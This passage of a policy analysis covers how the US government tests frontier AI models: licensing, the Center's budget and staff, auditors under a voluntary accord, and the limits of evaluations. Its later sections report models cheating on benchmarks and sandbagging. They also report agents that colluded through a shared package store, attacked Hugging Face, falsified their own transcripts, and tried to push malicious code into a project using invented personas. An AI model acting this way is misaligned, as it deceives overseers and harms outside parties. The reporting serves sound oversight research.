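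Under these rules, the developer of the imagined model would have to record the 55, consider whether its safeguards were good enough, and improve them if not. But it wouldn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing the model. If the office later had serious concerns, it could test the model and ask the developer to withdraw it. The EU therefore requires developers to test and report, and keeps the power to intervene. It requires prior approval only for products that already needed it, such as certain medical devices that contain AI.

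The EU's system is clearer than the American one about developers' obligations to the government, but it is not necessarily faster. The United States has no comparable law, yet it got two of Anthropic's models taken off the market the same day it sent a letter.

### The case for and against licensing

The best reason to require a licence is that some releases, such as the publication of a model's weights, can't be undone. The developer also knows far more about its model than anyone else, so it seems fair to ask the developer for the evidence. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that the Center stop models with unacceptably high risks and let the rest through. A company that wanted to be careful would no longer have to worry that a less careful rival could skip the test.

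A licence could also help developers. It would give them a firm answer, which no single office can give now, if it came with written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, and if Congress limited the use of other powers against an approved model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful models in 2023. The debate has since moved towards published safety frameworks.

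If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber capabilities, and a licence takes two months to approve, American defenders would lose between about a third and a half of the time in which they had a better model than attackers could download. The loss would be smaller if trusted defenders got the model during the review. A licence could also do little about a foreign company that published its weights online.

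Licensing also tends to favor large firms. If an application cost $3 million in tests, lawyers and staff, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.03% of it, while a start-up with $30 million would spend 10%. Congress could exempt small developers, as the June draft did for many of its duties by setting a $500 million limit. It would be better to exempt models that score low on a cheap first test, because a small company can still train or adapt a dangerous model.

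Political misuse is the objection I would put most weight on.

 

Under a licensing system, officials can hurt a company just by delaying its approval, whereas a power to block requires them to act openly and give a reason that a court can examine. All three new or revised bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter to Anthropic and answers to the president. Deadlines, written reasons and quick appeals would help, but judges often defer to the government on national security, and a company that expects to need another approval next year may prefer not to sue.

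A licence also makes a weak test decisive. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for private verifiers partly because adequate tests "don't exist yet". Suppose the limit is a 50 per cent success rate and a model's true rate is 55 per cent. On a test with 100 tasks, the model would score below 50 per cent about one time in seven by luck. If the developer could try three times with fresh tasks, the chance of at least one such score would be about 35 per cent. A licensing law would have to say how many attempts count, while a voluntary standard can leave that to the tester's judgement.

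Officials with a power to block would still have to rely on the same weak tests. When the evidence is unclear, requiring a licence keeps some harmless models off the market, whereas a power to block lets some dangerous ones onto it. For a closed model that its developer can withdraw within hours, the power to block seems the better choice, provided that someone is watching for misuse. The case for a licence is much stronger when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that may help people build biological weapons, because a mistake would be permanent.

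## Money, staff and outside testers

Licensing and the power to block a model both depend on someone testing the model in time. The Center has a small budget and no permanent director, so most plans for wider testing involve either greatly expanding it or using outside testers. Outside testers can do a lot of the work, but the government still needs skilled staff to check it.

### The Center's budget

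Published figures for the Center's annual budget range from $10 million to $15 million, mostly because they count different things. Congress gave the Center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, while NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the Center's base as $11 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the budget at $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so unless something replaced the loan, the Center now has a third less to spend. In November, ABC News still put the Center's allocation at $10 million a year.

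For fiscal 2027, NIST asked Congress for another $16 million, which would bring the Center's budget to $27 million. Of the increase, $11 million would go to rapid testing and $5 million to research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the Center's total as $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment of about $1 million for all of NIST's AI work.

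The money would pay for 34 new posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. (NIST also lists 93 existing AI posts, but those are for the whole agency.) NIST expects to fill the new posts gradually, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 people in the first year. Their pay and benefits would cost about $5.1 million, and NIST would spend about the same amount on research contracts and outside services.

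In return for the increase, NIST promised to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029. Without it, NIST expected to publish four or five a year. The Center published at least four in 2026, all on Chinese models, despite the June restriction. More money might not lead to more published reports if the White House can still ask the Center to withhold them.

The Center would grow while the rest of NIST shrank. The administration proposed cutting the budget for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $729 million, and the House went slightly lower, to $725 million, according to Gates and Szakal. Those laboratories employ statisticians and measurement scientists with skills a testing body needs, so the Center could lose some of their help.

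The Institute for Progress estimates that the Center needs $26 million a year to run basic tests on new models, or $84 million to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it. It based these estimates on conversations with people at evaluation organizations and on staffing at similar bodies, a sensible method that can give only a rough answer. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain. That comparison is less useful, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

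Computing makes up a little under $6 million of the $84 million estimate. That looks like enough for most agent tests. At the earlier estimate of $5,000 for a full run of a hacking benchmark, the money would pay for more than 1,000 runs. Running large open models on rented servers costs more, as does retraining a model so that it stops refusing. NIST's own request has no separate line for computing, though it includes $1.8 million for equipment.

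Few people in Washington openly defend the current budget. FedScoop (2026) reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the Center "can certainly benefit from more resources". In June, the chairman of the House Science Committee also supported providing more than the $20 million a year in the committee's bill, according to Roll Call.

### Changes at the top

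The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025. NIST also had no permanent director at the time (Fortune, 2025).

In April 2026 the Department of Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the Center. According to Tom's Hardware, Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job, but was out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. The department said it picked somebody else while Burns was still completing new-employee paperwork, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

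In both accounts, Burns had already given up the shares, which is the usual remedy for a financial conflict, and it hadn't been enough. A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI who is considering a government job may reasonably wonder whether giving up shares would be enough in their own case.

Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during President Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months, which the department confirmed to Axios on 20 July. The White House was still writing its framework for reviewing models, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called it a delicate moment for federal policy. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run both the Center and the rest of the agency.

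An acting director with another full-time job can keep the tests going, but has a harder time recruiting senior people or arguing with the White House about what the Center may publish. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the Center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings. Others think the Center might gain influence and money from being closer to the president. Both could happen, but a developer or foreign government that relied on the Center's results would care more about altered or suppressed findings.

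### Who the government can hire

The technical posts in NIST's request pay either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. The Institute for Progress puts the 2025 pay cap for ordinary federal staff in Washington at $195,200. In industry, new PhDs often earn twice the federal cap in total pay, and senior researchers five times or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. On those figures, a senior researcher who joined the Center could give up $800,000 a year. NIST can pay a few senior specialists above the ordinary cap, but it is generally a crime for a private company to top up a federal employee's salary.

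Some skilled people accept the lower pay. The Center's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many consider the Center's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. But a team that depends on people who can afford a large pay cut is likely to stay small.

Conflict-of-interest rules are harder on AI researchers than on most recruits because the researchers have often worked for the companies they would have to test. Federal employees may not work on a matter that affects their financial interests unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies, so a researcher with shares in a developer normally has to sell them or avoid working on that developer's models. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, and their owner may expect them to become much more valuable. Another rule generally keeps new employees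 off matters involving a former employer for a year unless their agency allows it. If three members of a 12-person team had just joined from the same developer, only nine could test that developer's next model without special permission.

Those rules are justified because a tester with $2 million in a company's shares has a financial interest in the result. Relaxing them would make hiring easier but the results less believable.

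Security clearances also cause delays, because investigators can take many months to check a candidate's finances, contacts and past. The government normally clears only citizens, and much of the AI industry's research staff comes from abroad. People without a clearance can still run unclassified tests, but they can't see the NSA's benchmark or check a model's answers against secret knowledge of weapons.

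The Center could borrow people instead. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and some non-profits can lend federal agencies staff and keep paying their salaries. Other agencies can also lend the Center employees or buy evaluation work from it. The Institute for Progress considers all of these stopgaps that wouldn't be enough even for its $26 million version.

### The British institute

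Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and says it has £66 million a year. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $86 million, or between six and nine times the Center's budget, depending on whether the American loan is included. UK AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion and can award more than £15 million in research grants. Like the Center, it has no permanent director. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

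The money seems to make a difference. In July Transformer compared the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and found that they credited UK AISI with discovering several weaknesses and the Center with none. This is an imperfect measure of their work, because developers decide what goes in system cards and the Center may have reported some flaws privately. The Center had found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent the year before. But UK AISI also publishes far more research and maintains the testing software that the Center uses.

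The UK's AI Security Institute has no more power over developers than the Center does. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government's legislative program for 2026 also contained no general AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026).

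The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a separate regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it considers UK AISI's technical ability world-class but disconnected from regulatory action. Developers have so far given UK AISI early access voluntarily, probably partly because of its skill. In return, they get a free list of flaws to fix. A company that expects bad results and doesn't want them documented has less reason to give access.

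### How many models twelve people can test

Suppose that developers release 60 models a year that should get a full government test, and that each test takes 12 staff-weeks. Testing them all would take 720 staff-weeks. Twelve testers who each spend 40 weeks a year on tests supply 480, enough for 40 models, so the other 20 would go untested. Testing those would take six more testers. The Institute for Progress estimates that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so six would cost about $2.1 million a year. NIST's request includes seven evaluation and hacking specialists, one more than this example requires.

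These inputs are invented, and the answer changes a lot with the time each test takes. If better software cut the time per test to 8 staff-weeks, the same 12 people could test all 60 models. If longer agent tasks and more transcripts raised it to 16 staff-weeks, they could test only 30.

A yearly total also doesn't show which months are busy. A test that takes 12 staff-weeks needs about three people to finish within a 30-day review, so 12 testers can handle four models at once. If five developers finish models in the same month, one has to wait or go without a test, even if the testers have little to do the next month.

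The Center could make better use of its staff by screening every model before choosing which ones to test fully. Suppose the first two staff-weeks of each test are a quick screen that shows whether the model is anywhere near a dangerous level. Screening all 60 models would take 120 staff-weeks, and the remaining 360 would cover the other ten weeks of testing for 36 models. The Center would complete four fewer full tests, but every model would get at least a screen. The screen would need decent elicitation, though, or dangerous models could pass because they looked harmless.

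### What happened with cryptographic modules

NIST has long shared testing with private laboratories through the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which it has run with Canada's cybersecurity agency since 1995. The program validates cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, such as a code library in a web browser or a chip in a security key. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use modules the program has validated.

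The developer of a module chooses and pays a laboratory to test it. Another NIST program accredits the laboratories, formally recognizing them as competent to run the tests. The laboratory checks the module against a published standard, currently FIPS 140-3, and sends a report to the government. A government reviewer reads the report, asks the laboratory questions and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that normally lasts five years.

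Commercial laboratories did the program's testing, but a backlog formed at the government review that followed. In the early 2020s, modules commonly waited more than a year for a reviewer after their laboratory had finished testing them. A rush to apply before an older version of the standard closed to new modules had made the backlog worse.

NIST tried several remedies. It automated the tests of basic algorithms, so a laboratory's computer now receives test inputs from a NIST server and sends back its outputs to be checked. It charges fees that help pay for reviews, and has worked on automating more of the evidence that laboratories submit. In 2024 it also began issuing interim certificates for some modules in the queue. These got products to buyers sooner, but they involve a lighter government review and last two years instead of five.

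A small shortage of reviewers can create a queue like this. If accredited laboratories tested all 60 AI models and the government needed three staff-weeks to review each report, the reviews would take 180 staff-weeks a year. Four reviewers would supply 160, leaving them 20 short each year. After three years, they would have 60 staff-weeks of unread reports, and a new report would wait about four and a half months for review. Z.ai released two models within two months of each other, so the first could be out of date before anyone in government read its report.

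Updates also cause trouble, because a certificate covers one version of a module and a changed version may have to be certified again. Agencies have sometimes had to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. AI developers change their models and filters much more often than vendors change these modules.

Laboratories that test cryptography should also be easier to accredit than those that test AI. With a given key and message, a standard encryption algorithm has one correct output, so a computer can mark the test. An AI testing laboratory has to judge how hard to push a model and how to interpret what it does. There is no settled method for testing agents yet, so accreditors can't confirm that a laboratory follows one, though they could confirm that it keeps proper records and protects developers' secrets.

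### Four ways to add testers

The government could hire more people, sponsor a laboratory, approve private testers, or let developers hire their own auditors. These arrangements give control to different people:

| | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger Center | Congress | The Center tests with its own staff | The Center, partner agencies and the developer; the public if officials publish it |
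| A federally funded research center | Mainly the Department of Commerce | The department picks the operator | The department; others as the contract allows |
| Accredited laboratories or independent verification organizations | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The tester, the developer and the supervising agency; the public may see only a certificate |
| Auditors hired by developers | The developer | The developer | The developer, which decides what to pass on |

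Expanding the Center would be the simplest option, and its staff could work directly with the NSA and the weapons laboratories, but it would still have federal pay scales and a political chain of command. Some lawmakers want to add private money through a NIST foundation, a non-profit that could pay for fellowships and partnerships. The foundation would need to be careful with donations from AI developers, because the Center tests their products.

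The Federation of American Scientists proposes a National AI Laboratory, which a university or non-profit would run for the Department of Commerce. The laboratory could pay more than the civil service, let its researchers publish, and both test models and study how to measure them. The Center would oversee it. The Federation later made a separate proposal to have existing defense laboratories check the classified benchmark.

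The Federation of American Scientists describes a prototype laboratory and a full version. The prototype, with a few dozen researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person, which looks too low for a laboratory meant to compete with AI companies for staff. At $350,000 per person, 700 people would cost $245 million.

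Setting up a laboratory would also take time, because the department would have to show that no existing source could do the work, publish at least three notices over 90 days, and find an operator. The National Cybersecurity research center, which MITRE runs for NIST, took 17 months from the first notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014. On that schedule, a laboratory announced in January 2027 would have an operator in June 2028, and would then have to hire people and build its tests. Federal rules also require the sponsor to have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work, so the department would still need a competent Center.

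Private laboratories, such as the verification organizations in some of the current bills, could start sooner, but developers might shop around for a lenient one. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The results, published in 2013, showed that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and that the factories cut their pollution.

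The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the auditors at random. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI agent. But all of the experiment's changes could work for AI. Developers could pay into a fund according to their revenue, and the Center could assign each model to an approved laboratory that has no conflict of interest and repeat a tenth of the tests itself. For 60 models, that would mean six retests. At the earlier rate, they would take 72 staff-weeks, which is less than two testers' work for a year.

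### The accord and its auditors

The Trump administration has so far opted for auditors whom the developers hire. Six companies signed a voluntary accord that the White House announced on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Center, did not sign. President Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", but ABC News reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

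The accord contained four commitments without dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- by 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
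- by 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The dates make the promises easier to check, because by New Year's Day outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is. The auditor's duties are less clear. The White House says the auditor will "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The published commitments name no standard that auditors must apply, set no minimum qualifications, and don't require anyone to publish the findings. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

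In practice, auditors may have to use each company's own standards, which the company need not write until a month after it hires its auditor. For example, one company's standard might forbid an agent from ever entering a computer system without permission, while another's might only require staff to investigate when it does. If both companies' agents break into a system and both companies investigate promptly, the first fails its audit and the second passes.

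American public companies pay their own financial auditors, as companies do under the AI accord, but the rules are tighter. Their accounts must follow common accounting rules, and since the Enron scandal a public board has inspected the auditors and can punish them. The accord has no common rules or inspections. The administration could supply part of what is missing fairly quickly by asking auditors to follow NIST's draft guide to benchmarks in their reports, which covers how to describe a test and its uncertainty. This would not help much with the break-ins, because the guide is mainly about capabilities.

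### What an auditor gets to see

An auditor's usefulness also depends on access. Someone who tests only the finished model can't tell how much of a company's progress comes from using AI to do AI research, because the evidence is in the company's internal records.

An auditor with access to those records could compare how long similar experiments took before and after staff began using a new model. If the time fell from four weeks to two, AI may have doubled the pace, or the company may just have bought more computers, which the records should also show. The auditor could then check whether the company's own risk report gave a fair account.

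A company may want to redact parts of an auditor's report before anyone else reads it. It would have a plausible reason, since competitors would like to know how it speeds up its research. But it could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers of the published version couldn't tell the difference.

If the published version says that research has become twice as fast but leaves out the experiments behind that figure, readers can't repeat the calculation or see whether choosing different experiments would have changed the result. They also can't tell whether another developer reporting the same speed-up measured the same thing.

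An auditor can reduce the problem by saying what kind of evidence each redaction covers and whether it should stay secret. A second reader with access to the full text could check that the published conclusions follow from it. The Center would be a natural choice, since it already has agreements with several of these companies and doesn't compete with them. But the companies might hesitate to show the full text to the department that forced Anthropic's models off the market in June.

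## What government testers can and cannot measure

Tests provide fairly good evidence that a model can do something, weaker evidence that it can't, and the weakest evidence that it won't do it in ordinary use.

A single success shows that a model has an ability, even if it took many attempts and a large computing budget. Kimi K3, for example, completed a simulated attack on a company network in only one of ten attempts. One success doesn't establish how often the model would succeed again. The main doubt about a success is whether the model did the task or found a way around it.

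A model's failure at a task is harder to interpret than its success. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, too few tokens or a broken tool. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts of agent tests and found refusals and tool faults among the failures. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, UK AISI compared ten ways of detecting it.

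Testers can make a claim that a model can't do a task more convincing by multiplying the budget to see whether the score changes, letting a second team try, or testing the easier steps that the task depends on. A model that can't find an obvious flaw in twenty lines of code is unlikely to write an attack on a web browser. If it finds the flaw and gets halfway to an attack, better software around the same model might let it finish. A claim that a model can't do something also goes out of date as people build better tools.

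The claim that a model won't do something is the hardest to support, because it covers every situation the model will encounter. In December 2025, the British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in the AI Security Institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior. It added that the results were not an assessment of real-world risk. Seven months later, agents in the institute's tests acted against real people. Those were newer models, so the first finding may well have been true of the models it covered.

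### What 1,000 clean trials show

Suppose testers give an agent 1,000 tasks and it never does the forbidden thing. If it has the same independent chance p of failing each task, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. In 10 million similar uses, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean about 30,000 failures.

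The true number could still be zero, but testers would need far more trials to show that it was even close to zero. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, so ruling out more than one failure in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. At the international network's settings and the price assumed earlier, one hacking attempt would cost at most $12.50, so 3 million would cost up to $37.5 million.

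The 0.3 per cent limit holds only for independent trials. If the 1,000 tasks are 100 situations repeated ten times each, with the same outcome every time, the limit rises to 3 per cent, or 300,000 failures in 10 million uses.

Real use may also differ from the test. People leave agents running for days, connect them to old company software and ask for things no tester thought of. Attackers deliberately search for wordings that get past a safeguard. If one wording in a million works, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker has to find it only once and can then share it. Real use can also be safer than the test suggests, since testers often turn off filters that ordinary users can't.

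A short test can miss a lot, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. The company reviewed the model for 24 hours before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behavior appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute still considers tests before release necessary but wants to rely more on gradual release and monitoring. That seems right for behavior that takes days to develop, though monitoring comes too late if a single failure would be catastrophic.

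### Cheating in the Center's own tests

In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman, of what was then CAISI, searched the records of the Center's past tests for successes that models had achieved by cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, whether or not the model broke a rule or knew that it had.

They found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer, such as a walkthrough on the internet. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix the cause of a failed check in a program, but it disabled the check instead.

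CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it had three AI models review each one, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). CAISI gave the models a list of known cheats, examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating before publication.

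| Benchmark | How models cheated | Runs solved by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, the Center's version (known software flaws) | Crashed the target without using the flaw | 4.8% |

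Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. CAISI found that every model it checked on Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, though none guessed right.

The study doesn't give corrected scores, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Counting each cheated success as a failure would lower the average score by 4.8 points on CVE-Bench and by about 0.3 points on each of the other two benchmarks. The effect varied by model. All five cases of passing the SWE-bench tests without a real fix came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its score was about one point too high. The same search found no cases for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. In a close comparison, this would have put the models that cheated less at a disadvantage.

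Other testers have seen larger effects. When Scale AI blocked agents' access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks and their answers, performance fell by about 15 per cent, according to CAISI's *Background* to the study. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate help. After CVE-Bench's developers closed a loophole that affected three tasks, agents' success rates fell by up to 10 per cent, ddkang reports in *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

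CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that testers review transcripts, close loopholes, state the rules clearly and enforce them. It also recommends that benchmark designers specify what agents may use, because the Center found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The Center has since taken its coding tests offline, but agents in its cyber tests may install software and visit approved sites.

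It also rewrote some of its rules so that agents on CVE-Bench may read the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but fail if they crash the server by some general method. The crash rule is right for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular flaw. But a criminal who only wanted the server offline wouldn't care which method worked, so testers should record what the agent managed to do as well as marking the attempt as a failure.

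More recent models still try to cheat. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked in its hacking tests attempted to do so. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1 per cent. That rate is not comparable with the Center's figures, because UK AISI counted attempts and defined cheating as breaking rules or leaving the task's scope.

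Asking the models about their cheating afterwards didn't work well. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. UK AISI says people review the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. UK AISI found no such trend and suspects that training methods matter more than capability. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that the more capable ones generally cheated more often. Some of the disagreement may arise because models had no honest way to succeed on these benchmarks, unlike on tasks they can solve.

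### When a model recognizes a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human comparison group. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name despite some countermeasures.

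Good test design seems to make it harder for models to recognize a test. Nexairi Mentis, a website that summarized another UK AISI study from the same month, reports that the models couldn't reliably tell the study's scenarios from real deployment. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 also showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it.

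A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, the measurement error can be large. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 per cent of real tasks, recognizes 80 per cent of tests, and never breaks the rule when it recognizes one. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the true figure. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Comparing the results with records of real use would help more, if the developer will share them.

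### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a given software flaw. Some tasks mistakenly included flaws that were impossible to exploit. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some discovered that they shared a store of software packages and used it as a message board.

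The evaluation group METR sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days to find out what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 11 July, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and began moving through its systems.

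The agents' main goal was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI hadn't turned on any such check, so the agents' existing answers would have passed. Agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but took part anyway, partly to help the other agents.

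The agents also learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained some falsified activity. The cases they noticed were small tests, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. This weakens transcript review, the main remedy for cheating. Testers need at least one set of logs that the agent can't reach.

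The investigation had limits. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The agreed questions didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or how the behavior arose in training. Most of the activity came from an internal model that the researchers couldn't query, and Redwood Research (2026), where Greenblatt works, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore much better evidence about the dangers of testing than about how OpenAI's products behave for customers.

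Government testers had a similar problem the same month. On 21 July, UK AISI described a model that had been given a task that was impossible by mistake and had tried to break into the institute's test systems from an outside service. A week later, the institute discovered a more serious incident on the live internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of lasting harm.

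In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. UK AISI allowed open internet access and turned off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability, and it admits that it didn't reconsider these choices quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a reason for internet access, checks that tasks are solvable, and is building monitoring that can stop an agent during a test.

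Anthropic has reported four more incidents, all in hacking tests built by one partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that mistakes real use for a test can do more immediate damage than one that makes the reverse mistake, though testers usually worry about it less.

Testers can sometimes use simulations to look for dangerous behavior more safely. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But a model may recognize a simulation, so the safer test may also be less realistic.

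### Official guidance on incidents

In October 2026 the Center and two other agencies published advice for organizations that train or test agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten voluntary practices, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. The official term for the problem is "SI control incident", though Townsend (2026) uses the popular name, "rogue AI agents", in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

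An agent causes a control incident when it takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. An agent that obeys an instruction a criminal hid in an email hasn't caused a control incident, because someone gave the instruction. Near-misses, which could foreseeably have become incidents, also deserve attention. UK AISI's first alert in July would probably count as at least a near-miss.

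Several of the practices address what went wrong in the July tests. Organizations should:

- keep agents from communicating except through intended channels, which OpenAI's shared package store failed to do;
- restrict internet access to a list of approved sites where they can, and monitor the rest;
- assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in security;
- prepare a quick way to stop an agent, and practise using it;
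- check that containment works before restarting the agents;
- tell affected parties and the government, and share information publicly.

These precautions are sensible, and most would cost little compared with training a frontier model. But an organization can ignore them, including the one to tell the government. The agencies have also left a severity scale for later work, so two companies might rate the same incident very differently.

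Better security also won't remove an agent's willingness to attack someone. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Controls can also make measurement harder. An agent without internet access may fail a task that a criminal's agent would complete, so a finding that it can't do the task is less convincing. Putting a copy of the useful parts of the internet inside the sandbox would solve part of this problem, but someone has to build the copy and keep it up to date.

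### What governments know, and what developers know

Governments have some knowledge that companies can't buy. A weapons scientist with a security clearance may see that a harmless-looking answer supplies a missing step, or that an alarming one wouldn't work. Intelligence agencies know which methods foreign hackers use and which targets they choose. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits governments with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling. Outsiders can't judge how much the secret knowledge improves the tests, because the results are secret too.

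The Center can also compare rival companies' models before release and with their filters off, whereas a competitor has to wait for the release and then usually test through the filters. If the Center finds a weakness in one company's agent, it can check whether the other companies' agents have it. Few private testers have agreements with so many developers.

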